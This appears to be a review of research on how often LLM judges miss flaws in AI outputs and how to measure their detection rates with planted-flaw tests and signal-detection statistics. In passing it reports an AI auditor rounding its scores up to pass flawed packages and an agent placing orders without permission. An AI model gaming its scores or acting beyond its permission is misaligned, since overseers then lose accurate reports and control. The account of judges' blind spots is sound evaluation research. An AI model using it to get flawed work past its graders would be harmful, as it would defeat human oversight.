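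The rubric was also incomplete. Over the whole study, reviewers found 30 recurring kinds of defect, and half of them, such as losing track of the cart or ignoring an allergy, fit none of its three criteria. Zhang and colleagues say the judge's observations can't reach the gate without new categories, which seems too strong. A rule that blocks every conversation with a bug note would need no new categories, although it would treat an order placed without permission the same as an unfriendly greeting.

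Such a rule would also block 57% of the conversations, and it's unclear how many of them should be blocked, because the researchers did not check the judge's notes against human labels. Two people independently labelled 80 test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Together they flagged only 16, a fifth of the sample. They probably missed others, since seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. Still, many of the judge's notes may be false alarms. The judge plausibly noticed most of the defects, but the study doesn't prove it.

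The study has other limits. It covers one product for one coffee brand, and the company tested its own product. It includes only 23 defects, so the 95% interval for the gate's detection rate runs from 0 to 14%, and that count rests on one analyst's review. Because the gate raised no flags, a statistical correction for missed flaws has no data to adjust. The program that generated the conversations also produced a disproportionate number of complicated ones, which contain more of the defects that the system handles worst.

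Zhang and colleagues report that detection falls as a defect depends on more of the conversation. They rate detection "medium" for defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It is low for items that appear in the cart without an order, very low for mishandled confirmations, and close to none when the agent loses track of what "my order" refers to. In the allergy conversation, a friendly reply that confirms the order looks fine by itself and is dangerous only because of the allergy and the dairy already in the cart. The conversation passed the checks, and the case was filed under brand voice.

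These ratings are rough labels without counts, and they fit the judge's own notes badly. Of the 125 notes, 105 were about confirmations, a class rated among the hardest. The number of turns may not be what makes a flaw hard to catch either. The system rarely catches a wrong price, even though it appears in a single reply, because the judge would have to compare the price with the cart data. In all the hard cases, the judge must compare two pieces of information. It may not always have had both, since the paper describes the judge in one place as scoring the transcript and in another as scoring only the final reply. If it scored only the final reply, the flaw was lost at step 1.

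### Evidence and attention

A simple test for step 1 is to give the judge more evidence and see whether it finds more flaws. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) reports such a test on short synthetic texts with 11 planted flaws in causal reasoning. A judge that worked from retrieved passages found eight. Given the full text for each aspect it had to check, it found all 11. The three it had missed were omissions, which are hard to confirm from a few passages. The language-model judges also raised concerns about 11 to 16% of the unaltered aspects of the flawed texts. Supplying all the evidence is harder when judging AI agents, because their transcripts may not contain it.

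In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific papers with 145 planted errors and found only a small fraction of them. They found even fewer when they were also given the papers' figures. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify what they read roughly doubled detection. Since the papers hadn't changed, the models had been missing errors they were able to find.

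A judge can also miss a flaw because of the order in which it works. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied research packages that contain claims, code, results and a log of failed attempts. They planted five errors in each of 23 packages and had an auditor, an agent built on Claude, look for them. The auditor found all 23 claims that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that cited a non-existent claim. They think the auditor went through each package claim by claim and so never reached an experiment that no claim mentioned. An ordinary program could find such experiments by comparing two lists.

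A judge can flag an answer without noticing its flaw. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives judges a deliberately incomplete record and scores each finding by the reason given, because judges can easily flag something for the wrong reason in that task. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a second model read the judge's explanation, which counts as correct only if it names the planted error. A general remark that the other answer is more accurate doesn't count. This check can still miss cases where the flaw influenced the score but doesn't appear in the explanation.

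### Mistakes that the judge shares with the author

A judge can carefully check an answer against all the evidence and still miss an error because it is prone to the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text with errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise.

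In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

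The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and the judge answers 70 of those questions correctly and so rejects the model's answers to them. The judge is also wrong on the other 30. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge passes 18, compared with 10 if the errors were random. It rejects the remaining 12 only because its own wrong answer is different. In the real data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

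Some of this agreement may not be specific to language models. Certain wrong options mislead people too, and where the official answer is wrong, two models that are both right will seem to share an error. Scoring against a fixed answer key is also a crude substitute for a judge that reads the other model's reasoning, which could expose the mistake or make it more convincing.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of judges from different providers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. If eight of ten judges prefer an answer but three of the eight share a blind spot, the vote is weaker evidence than eight independent votes would be. An evaluator can test whether a judge shares the answer's mistake by asking it the original question without showing it the answer.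 If the judge makes the same mistake, telling it to check more carefully probably won't help, and it needs a reliable source to check the answer against.

### The pull of a good style

Fluent writing can hide a flaw from the judge at step 2 or lead the judge to excuse it at step 4. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 biases of language-model judges, several of which concern style. A judge with verbosity bias prefers longer answers, and one with authority bias prefers answers that cite a source. To test for authority bias, Ye, Wang and colleagues add an invented book reference to one of two answers and check whether the judge changes its preference. They also lengthen answers or change their emotional tone. These changes don't make an answer more correct, so if a judge consistently switches to the altered answer, the style must be the cause. They conclude that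 advanced models did well overall but still had significant biases on some tasks.

A judge can pass these tests and still detect flaws poorly. For example, one that always picks the first answer would never change its preference, whatever the researchers added. The healthcare review provides more direct evidence, reporting that judges confuse surface features with substance. On summaries of clinical documents, some judges tracked expert ratings less closely than BERTScore, an automatic similarity metric.

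### Flaws that judges name but don't score

Some of the clearest losses at step 4 come from maths exams. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four language models mark 224 answers by high-school students. One student, asked to simplify a trigonometric function, wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" in its explanation but then gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini gave credit for later steps that followed logically from the wrong function, as many teachers would, but the experts treated the mistake as invalidating those steps.

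Gemini's score was at least two points off on 64 of the 224 student answers (29%). Mao and colleagues attribute 26 of these cases to how severely it penalised errors, the most common cause. A second person re-marked 50 answers and never differed from the first by two points, so ordinary disagreement between markers doesn't explain the gap. But Gemini was at least two points off on only 13% of solutions written by language models.

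Liu, Pei and colleagues saw the same thing with planted errors. In 22 of the 23 packages, their auditor found a claim recommending a method that the log listed as a failure, and labelled the problem "critical". The rubric prescribes a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 for such a contradiction, but the auditor gave 3 or 4 every time.

An older experiment suggests that most missed flaws never reach step 4. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in model answers and collected the cases where a judge scored the flawed answer the same as the original. They then had another model search the judge's explanations for any mention of an error, which recovered only a few of the missed flaws. The newer judges in the exam and auditor studies may notice more, but the tasks are too different to tell.

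In that experiment, GPT-4 Turbo failed to lower the score for 54% of the answers with factual errors when given a simple prompt, and for 73% when given a rubric. One reason may be that the rubric prompt used a three-point scale, which leaves little room to mark down a small flaw. A five-point scale did slightly better. The rubric did help with harmless rewrites, 96% of which kept their score, up from 71%. It seems to have made the scores steadier in general, but also less sensitive to errors.

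Longer scales have a similar problem, because judges use only part of them. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the better answer in a pair often got more than 8 out of 10, and the worse one only slightly less. When the researchers asked for the same rating ten times, about one in five ratings, and often more, differed from the most common one. That much variation can easily hide a one-point deduction for a subtle flaw.

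Judges can also be too harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested several on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, and between 88% and 99.5% of each judge's errors were scores below the human label. Harshness doesn't help a judge detect flaws if it marks sound work down just as much.

Evaluators can look for losses at step 4 in two ways. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check whether each explanation supports its score. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a warning sign in which the judge gives two answers equal scores but prefers one in a direct comparison. A flaw is also easier to notice next to a sound answer, though, so this comparison doesn't test scoring alone.

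### From the score to the decision

An acceptance check that uses the judge's scores can still let a flaw through. Each of the 23 research packages contained five planted errors, but in 17 of them the auditor used by Liu, Pei and colleagues rounded its average score up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The researchers recommend that judges only list their findings and that ordinary code calculate the verdict. This would prevent the rounding and the mismatch between findings and scores, but the verdict would still depend on whether the judge found the flaw and rated its severity correctly.

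The code that processes a judge's verdicts can also have bugs. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models abandon their answers under pressure, used a program that searched each of the judge's verdicts for the word "CORRECT". "INCORRECT" contains that word, so the program counted every negative verdict as positive. The researchers noticed the bug because the totals were impossible given the transcripts they had read. Otherwise, they might have blamed the model or the judge.

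### What judges and metrics have in common

Some of these causes also affect PSNR and BLEU. A single overall score hides a local error. The metrics average the error with the rest of the output, while a judge weighs it against everything the answer gets right, as Gemini did with the student's later steps. A judge that gives higher scores to confident, detailed prose resembles an image metric that rewards crisp texture, whether or not the texture is real. Both judges and metrics can also lack the information needed to detect the flaw.

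Other causes are new with language-model judges and don't arise with a fixed formula such as PSNR. A judge can call something a major error and still award most of the points, or classify a problem with an allergy as one of tone. It can also share beliefs with the model whose output it grades. Shared beliefs are probably the hardest of these to deal with, because the judge's explanation will sound reasonable and a second judge may well agree with it. The disconnected gate, by contrast, has little to do with language models, since a company can ignore any score.

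Language-model judges have one advantage over metrics like PSNR, which is that they leave written explanations. A PSNR of 42 dB doesn't show whether an image has a ruined patch, or where it is. A company that keeps its judge's explanations can search them for flaws that the judge mentioned but that never lowered a score or blocked a release. To find flaws that the judge never mentioned, the company has to start from outputs whose flaws are already known.

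## How a grader's detection rate is measured

The easiest way to get outputs with known flaws is to make them. Testers take outputs they believe are sound, put one flaw into each, and count how many the grader flags. Software engineers have long checked test suites the same way, by putting bugs into working programs and seeing whether any test fails.

The number of planted flaws a grader flags means little by itself, because a grader that flags everything will flag them all. Most of the steps in a good planted-flaw test are meant to rule out ways of scoring high without being able to tell flawed outputs from sound ones.

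### The planted-flaw test, step by step

1. Choose outputs that are sound.
2. Make one small edit to each output that creates a flaw, and record the flaw's kind, place and severity.
3. Check by hand or by machine that the edit created that flaw and no other.
4. Make a matching edit that changes the wording or layout but not the quality.
5. Give the grader every version separately, in random order, with no hint of which is which.
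6. Count how often it flags each version, and whether it names the planted flaw.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) follows most of these steps for AI agents that work with electronic patient records. The agents look up lab results and order drugs, tests and referrals on a test server, and a language-model judge decides whether each run was correct and safe.

Sound runs were scarce because the benchmark's own grader accepted fewer than half of the agents' 1,260 runs, and Ghafouri kept only those that also passed a stricter, step-by-step check by a program. Ghafouri filled the gaps with scripted runs, especially for medication orders. The stricter check matters because if a run labeled sound contains an overlooked error, a judge that correctly flags it is counted as raising a false alarm.

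Each of the 416 faulty copies contains one error, such as a tenfold overdose or an order placed without the laboratory test that should come first. If a copy had two errors, a flag wouldn't show which one the judge had caught. If the agent's final answer repeated an altered value, Ghafouri changed it there too. Otherwise a judge could have caught the error from the mismatch between the two numbers, without any knowledge of doses.

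Edits meant to introduce flaws need checking because some fail. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model exaggerate scientific claims. In 246 of 288 cases, at least two of their three annotators agreed that the new version claimed more. Without that check, about 15% of the "flaws" would not have been flaws, and judges would have been marked wrong for correctly ignoring them.

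A language model can do the checking more cheaply, but someone then has to test how well it checks. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) took edits that two checking models had accepted, planted a known error in each, and measured how often the models still accepted them. Both models accepted garbled text and changed occupations at most 10% of the time.

The harmless edits show whether the grader reacts to the flaw or to any change at all. Ghafouri reordered the fields in some requests and added a trailing zero to some reported numbers. Rewording is riskier because it can change a claim's meaning. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad claims with filler, it added phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new. The annotators judged by majority vote that 67% of the first 46 padded claims had changed in meaning. Three rewrites of the instructions didn't solve the problem,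 but a simple program that searched for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%.

Testers should show the grader the original and edited versions separately, because if the two are side by side, the grader only has to spot the difference. They should also have it grade the unedited outputs several times. Otherwise, a grader whose verdicts change at random will seem to detect some of the flaws.

For the count, Ghafouri compares each faulty copy with its own sound original:

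Δ = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty copy − pairs where it flags only the original) / all pairs

Over the same pairs, this equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The results below are averages over six judges instructed to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ for errors that leave the final answer unchanged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate for the 12 most dangerous errors |
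|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 54% | 79% |
| Answer and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% | 100% |
| Answer, actions and the records returned | 0.81 | 7% | 97% |

None of the 12 most dangerous errors changed the final answer, so judges that saw only the answer could not notice them. Those judges still flagged 79% of the errors, and a paper that reported only this detection rate would have made them look fairly safe. The table also shows that a detection rate depends on both the judge and the evidence it gets, since the same six models went from useless to fairly good when the evidence changed.

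### Hits for the right reason

Suppose a judge detects 30% of planted flaws and also flags something irrelevant in 40% of all outputs, flawed or not. It will flag 58% of the flawed outputs (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), nearly twice its real detection rate. Subtracting the 40% false-alarm rate gives 18%, which is too low because some of the flaws it detected were in outputs it would have flagged anyway.

A hit should therefore count only if the judge names the planted flaw. Ghafouri asks each judge for the step where the run went wrong and the type of error. When judges explain in free text, someone has to decide whether a complaint refers to the right flaw, and that decision can also be wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses two methods to decide. The strict one requires the judge's quotation to overlap with the passage that human annotators marked, so it can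 reject a correct complaint that paraphrases the passage. The generous one uses a small language model, which may accept a vague complaint. The two methods give different results, and the paper reports both.

### Holding still and moving are separate

Much research on judges makes harmless edits and checks that the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass that kind of test perfectly. They measure two quantities:

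- S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- R is the share of harmful edits after which the verdict changes.

S is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit, and R is the probability that it changes its verdict after a harmful one. Each can take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of the other, so a high S doesn't imply a high or low R. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after any edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R doesn't help, because both of these useless judges would score 0.5.

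This proof is about possible judges, so the two quantities could still be correlated in real ones. The older experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues suggests they aren't always, since the rubric made GPT-4 Turbo's scores steadier but less sensitive to errors. That experiment also weakens the claim by Chen and colleagues that earlier work never measured the second property.

Chen and colleagues' test concerns whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked them, and judges from still other families graded the results. Three annotators decided which edits changed the claim, without knowing which version had been edited. The researchers asked each of seven judges for a graded score and set the pass mark themselves, so that each judge's verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of harmless edits.

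On average, the judges ignored most harmless edits (S = 0.945) but detected only about one in three harmful ones (R = 0.319).

| Edit | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" becomes "all") | 45% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | 45% |
| Condition removed | 38% |
| One observation restated as a general property | 36% |
| Wider population | 30% |
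| Intensifier added ("substantially") | 24% |
| Hedge removed ("may improve" becomes "improves") | 21% |
| Harmless edits | about 6% |

On average, the judges noticed 38% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases and 26% of those that only made it sound more certain. All seven judges noticed the first kind more often, though for one of them the difference was tiny. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the typical edit of each kind changed the length by about 5%.

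The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.56, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.09. Chen and colleagues deny that the result is due to weak judges, but all seven are smaller or cheaper models, so the average may not hold for the strongest judges available. Some judges may also have detected a change but lowered the score too little to cross the pass mark. The harmless edits that survived checking were mostly simple, such as new formatting or a different word order, so the true S could be lower.

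Judges like these can still do well on the usual benchmarks. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to identify which of two answers a benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and character patterns. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Label set | Correct guesses from surface form alone |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
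| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove length cues from a benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers made sure that the preferred answer was never the longer one, so that judges would not score better by favoring long answers. In the released data, however, the preferred answer is longer in 40% of pairs, and always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

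The MT-Bench figure may reflect a real preference for answers with a certain length or layout, in which case the labels are a fair record of people's taste. Even so, agreeing with 70% of those votes is little evidence that a judge understands the answers. Testing a judge with a planted flaw avoids most of this problem, because the versions with and without the flaw are nearly the same in form.

### Tools that run the audit

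*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) is one of two recent tools that automate much of this work. It takes a company's judge and some sample items, makes harmless and harmful edits to the items, and has a second model check the edits. It then runs the judge on every item, edited and unedited, and repeats the runs on the unedited ones. On school-level maths problems, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the correct labels 98% of the time, but it changed its verdict after only 49% of the harmful edits.

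That result came from edits written by one model. When another model wrote the edits, the same judge's detection rate on the same kind of problems reached 68%. Across the judges and tasks, swapping the model that wrote the edits changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average and the response to harmless edits by only 0.5. So a detection rate also depends on which model planted the flaws, and is hard to interpret without that information.

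*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the same edit can be harmful for one judge and harmless for another. Extra detail should lower a score for concision, but it may raise a score for coverage. SANE therefore derives its tests from the description of what a judge is supposed to measure. Language models then check that the test fits the judge's purpose, that the text was edited as the test requires, and that the expected change in score applies to that text. Across five kinds of judge, SANE produced 3.7 times as many valid groups of tests as RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, which draws on a fixed list.

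### Sensitivity and threshold

A judge can catch more flaws because it distinguishes flawed from sound work better, or because it flags more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It models the judge as giving each output a suspicion score and flagging those that score above a threshold. Flawed outputs score higher on average than sound ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

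Let both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound outputs and on d′ for flawed ones. If the threshold is t, then the false-alarm rate F is the area of the sound curve above t, and the detection rate H is the area of the flawed curve above t. Write z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) ≈ 1.96. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, and measuring t from the midpoint between the curves gives the criterion c:

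d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the judge separates the groups better. A positive c means it is biased against flagging, and a negative c means it is biased toward flagging. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to whether a model uses a tool at the right times. Two models in the paper had balanced accuracies (the average of their success rates on the two kinds of case) of 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time.

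Here are two imaginary judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate H | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 1.036 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −0.674 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.90 | 1.71 |
| Criterion c | 0.70 | −0.18 |

Judge B catches far more flaws, but on this model only because it flags outputs more readily. If Judge A's threshold were lowered until it also flagged 25% of sound outputs, Judge A would catch 89% of the flaws, compared with 85% for Judge B. A company that wants more detection would then do better to keep Judge A and lower its threshold.

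That advice depends on the two bell curves being equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this for three small language models, using as evidence the probability that each model gave its own answers to factual questions. The curves were never equally wide. Plotting z(H) against z(F) for many thresholds gives a line with a slope of 1 when the widths are equal, and Cacioli found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84. Judging other models' work is a different task, but unequal widths are plausible there too, since some flaws are blatant and others barely visible.

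This can reverse the comparison. With a slope of 0.6, Judge A would catch only about 80% of flaws at a false-alarm rate of 25%, fewer than Judge B. It's safer to ask both judges for graded scores, adjust the thresholds until their false-alarm rates match, and then compare their detection rates. This method doesn't assume bell curves.

### When a detailed account makes judges more suspicious

AI agents often deliver an answer along with an account of how they reached it. If the account is confident ("I verified every requirement"), a judge might be less likely to notice an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this with 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. In one task, the user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. The assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three requirements or one that is too expensive,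 and in one of the reviews shown to the judge, a customer complains about an $80 meal.

The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account. Five language models each judged every recommendation with no account, with a four-step summary, with a check of each requirement, and with that check plus a claim to have re-examined the requirement that the bad restaurant violates. This gave 4,551 usable judgments.

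The judges rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account, and in 98.1% of those rejections they named the requirement that the restaurant violated. But they also rejected more of the good recommendations when given an account. When the reviews didn't show which restaurant they were about, this false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate rose from 58% to 96% with the most elaborate account, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less.

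| Account | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false check | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that detailed accounts moved the judges' threshold but not their sensitivity, although accuracy alone would suggest that the judges got worse at telling good from bad. Their conclusion is likely but not certain, because the errors were so easy to catch that H was near 100%. When H is exactly 100%, z(H) is infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to get a usable number, and d′ then depends partly on how many judgments they collected. If the detailed accounts had made good recommendations look worse without changing how bad ones looked, sensitivity would have fallen, but H would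 still have been near 100%.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the judge's objection was that the review didn't identify the restaurant. Labelling the reviews eliminated this objection and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65% with the most elaborate account. Even with the labels, longer accounts led to more false alarms in three of the five models.

Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the detailed account prevents 7 misses and adds about 105 false alarms. The extra suspicion is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, which might be true of a dangerous medical error. The study has little bearing on subtle flaws because the judge always had the review that exposed the error.

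### Severity levels and the smallest flaw caught

A single detection rate mixes flaws that any reader would notice with flaws that hardly anyone would. Testers can instead choose several levels of severity in advance, plant flaws at each level, and plot the detection rate against severity. To compare graders fairly, they choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%. They run each grader on sound outputs, set its threshold so that it flags 5% of them, and apply that threshold to the flawed outputs.

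Suppose a judge's d′ is 0.6 for the mildest flaws and rises by 0.6 with each level. The model with two bell curves then gives these detection rates:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 15% | 33% | 56% | 77% | 91% |
| Detection at 20% false alarms | 40% | 64% | 83% | 94% | 98% |

The smallest flaws that this judge catches at least 75% of the time are level 4 at a 5% false-alarm rate and level 3 at a 20% rate, so a claim that a judge catches level 3 flaws is incomplete without the false-alarm rate.

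*EduPanel* (2026) gives such a curve at three error sizes for human experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the experts caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so detection stayed below the 75% line even for the largest errors.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on pairs of answers in which the better one met between one and five more requirements. All three always picked the better answer when the gap was five. When the gap was one, they picked it 61%, 94% and 100% of the time, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the judge with 94% picked a winner between two equally good answers 26% of the time, while the other two nearly always did. A stricter prompt stopped the 94% judge from picking winners between equally good answers,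 but its detection rate at a gap of one fell to 50%. The prompt seems to have raised the judge's threshold for picking a winner, though two prompts are too few to show that its sensitivity stayed the same.

Ghafouri's scale ranks errors by harm instead of size. It puts a tenfold overdose at the highest of four levels and a dose ten times too low one level below, although the two edits are about the same size. Detection rates need not rise smoothly with harm, because a judge may miss a deadly error that changes one digit. Levels also may not be comparable across kinds of flaw, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) notes about its own scale of subtle, clear and blatant errors in papers.

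### How many flaws are enough

A judge that catches all of 60 planted flaws may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is m and the flaws are independent, it catches all 60 with probability (1 − m)⁶⁰. That probability falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%, so a perfect result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%. When a judge misses none of the flaws, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of flaws. Usami and colleagues report a similar limit for false preferences between two identical answers, where 0 cases in 102 still allow a rate of up to 2.9%.

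To bring the upper limit on its miss rate down to 1%, a judge would have to catch 299 flaws without a miss. A judge that caught all 12 of Ghafouri's most dangerous errors could still have a miss rate as high as 22%. Splitting the flaws by severity makes this harder, because each level needs enough flaws of its own. The uncertainty is larger still when the judge catches only some of the flaws. If it catches 30 of 60, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 37% to 63%.

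Repeating the same test doesn't add independent evidence. The 4,551 judgments in the restaurant study come from only 19 tasks, and five flaws planted in the same document are all affected by whatever makes that document easy or hard to grade. Ghafouri therefore calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, with all their runs. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes a large sample, because even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 2% of real outputs are flawed, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 49 false alarms per 1,000 outputs, compared with at most 20 correct detections.

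### Planted flaws and natural ones

Instead of planting flaws, people can read real outputs and mark every flaw they find. Kumar and colleagues used a collection of answers marked this way. In one, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the careful-sounding answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it flagged the answer when it was also given the passages. A tester who plants flaws by changing numbers and names might never think to plant a false claim that information is missing.

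If 2% of outputs are flawed, an exhaustive review has to cover about 3,000 outputs to collect 60 flawed ones, and reviewers will still tend to overlook subtle flaws. Planting flaws in outputs avoids both problems but replaces the natural mix of flaws with whatever the tester chose.

Planted flaws may be easier to catch than natural ones. An edit can clash with the rest of the text, and a judge is less likely to share a planted mistake than one that a similar model made by itself. The brain-scan detector built with HalluGen did worse on real restorations than on either kind of planted flaw, which fits this pattern. But planted flaws may also be harder to catch, because a model that misunderstands a question often makes several related mistakes, any of which could alert the judge, while a good planted flaw is a single change in otherwise sound work.

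The choice of flaws can matter more than either effect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions. A test with only inserted mistakes would have missed that weakness, and the same systems would probably have scored much lower if every error had been an omission. Litvak says nobody knows how the planted mix compares with the errors in real papers.

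Some evidence suggests that tests using planted flaws can at least rank judges correctly. Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE's ranking of 11 judge models with their ranking on FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.85. The ranking from RAND's harness had a correlation of only 0.10 with the same labels, so planting flaws doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that a judge that catches 80% of planted flaws also catches 80% of natural ones. To estimate the detection rate for natural flaws, testers need a detection rate for each kind of flaw and a human-reviewed sample of real outputs to determine how common each kind is.

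## Detection of planted errors in short answers and images

FBI, the 2024 experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, tests judges on ordinary chatbot answers. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then rewrite its answers with 22 kinds of error. One kind changes a number, such as 1987 to 1887, and another changes only the final result of a worked maths solution. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 are flawed and 516 are harmless rewrites.

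The five judges were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading. These models are now old, so their miss rates are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between grading formats are still informative. The study used three:

- **Single score.** The judge sees one answer at a time, and misses a flaw if it doesn't score the flawed answer lower than the original.
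- **Pairwise.** The judge sees both versions and picks the better one, once in each order. It misses the flaw unless it picks the original both times.
- **Reference.** The judge scores the flawed answer with the original beside it as a model answer, and misses the flaw if it gives full marks.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo missed errors in each of the four abilities tested. The last column gives the share of harmless rewrites that it did not penalize.

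| | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning | Harmless rewrites left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, simple prompt | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Pairwise, detailed prompt | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

The other judges mostly did worse without a reference. With a single score, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of the factual errors and Claude 3 Opus missed 84%. Llama 3 missed 87%, according to the raw counts. The paper reports 95%, but that can't be right because the same calculation gives miss rates above 100% for some kinds of error.

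With a reference, Llama 3 missed only 1% of factual errors, far fewer than any other judge, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites, so it was marking down nearly everything. Prometheus 2 gave full marks more often to answers with factual errors (62%) than to harmless rewrites (38%). The comparison is rough because the rewrites come from all four abilities, but it's hard to see how a judge like that could be useful for finding factual errors.

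GPT-4 Turbo's results also varied a lot by kind of error:

| Share of flaws missed | Single score | Pairwise | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent passages | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Fact reversed | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Wrong number in a factual answer | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong final result, correct working | 44% | 34% | 1% |
| Misspelling | 80% | 93% | 14% |
| Important fact removed | 64% | 87% | 52% |
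| Events in the wrong order | 75% | 97% | 66% |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo a reference nearly eliminated its misses when the flawed answer contained something false, but helped much less when a fact was missing or the order was wrong. The model may have checked each statement in the answer against the reference without checking whether the answer included everything in the reference. The auditor that Liu, Pei and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, and the psychology errors that no system caught in Litvak's study were all omissions.

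### From typos to reordered sentences

*DHP Benchmark* damages text at the character level with typos and deletions, at the word level with grammatical errors and swapped names, and at the sentence level with reordering and factual contradictions. It tests 19 models from eight families on summaries, story endings, question answering and translation.

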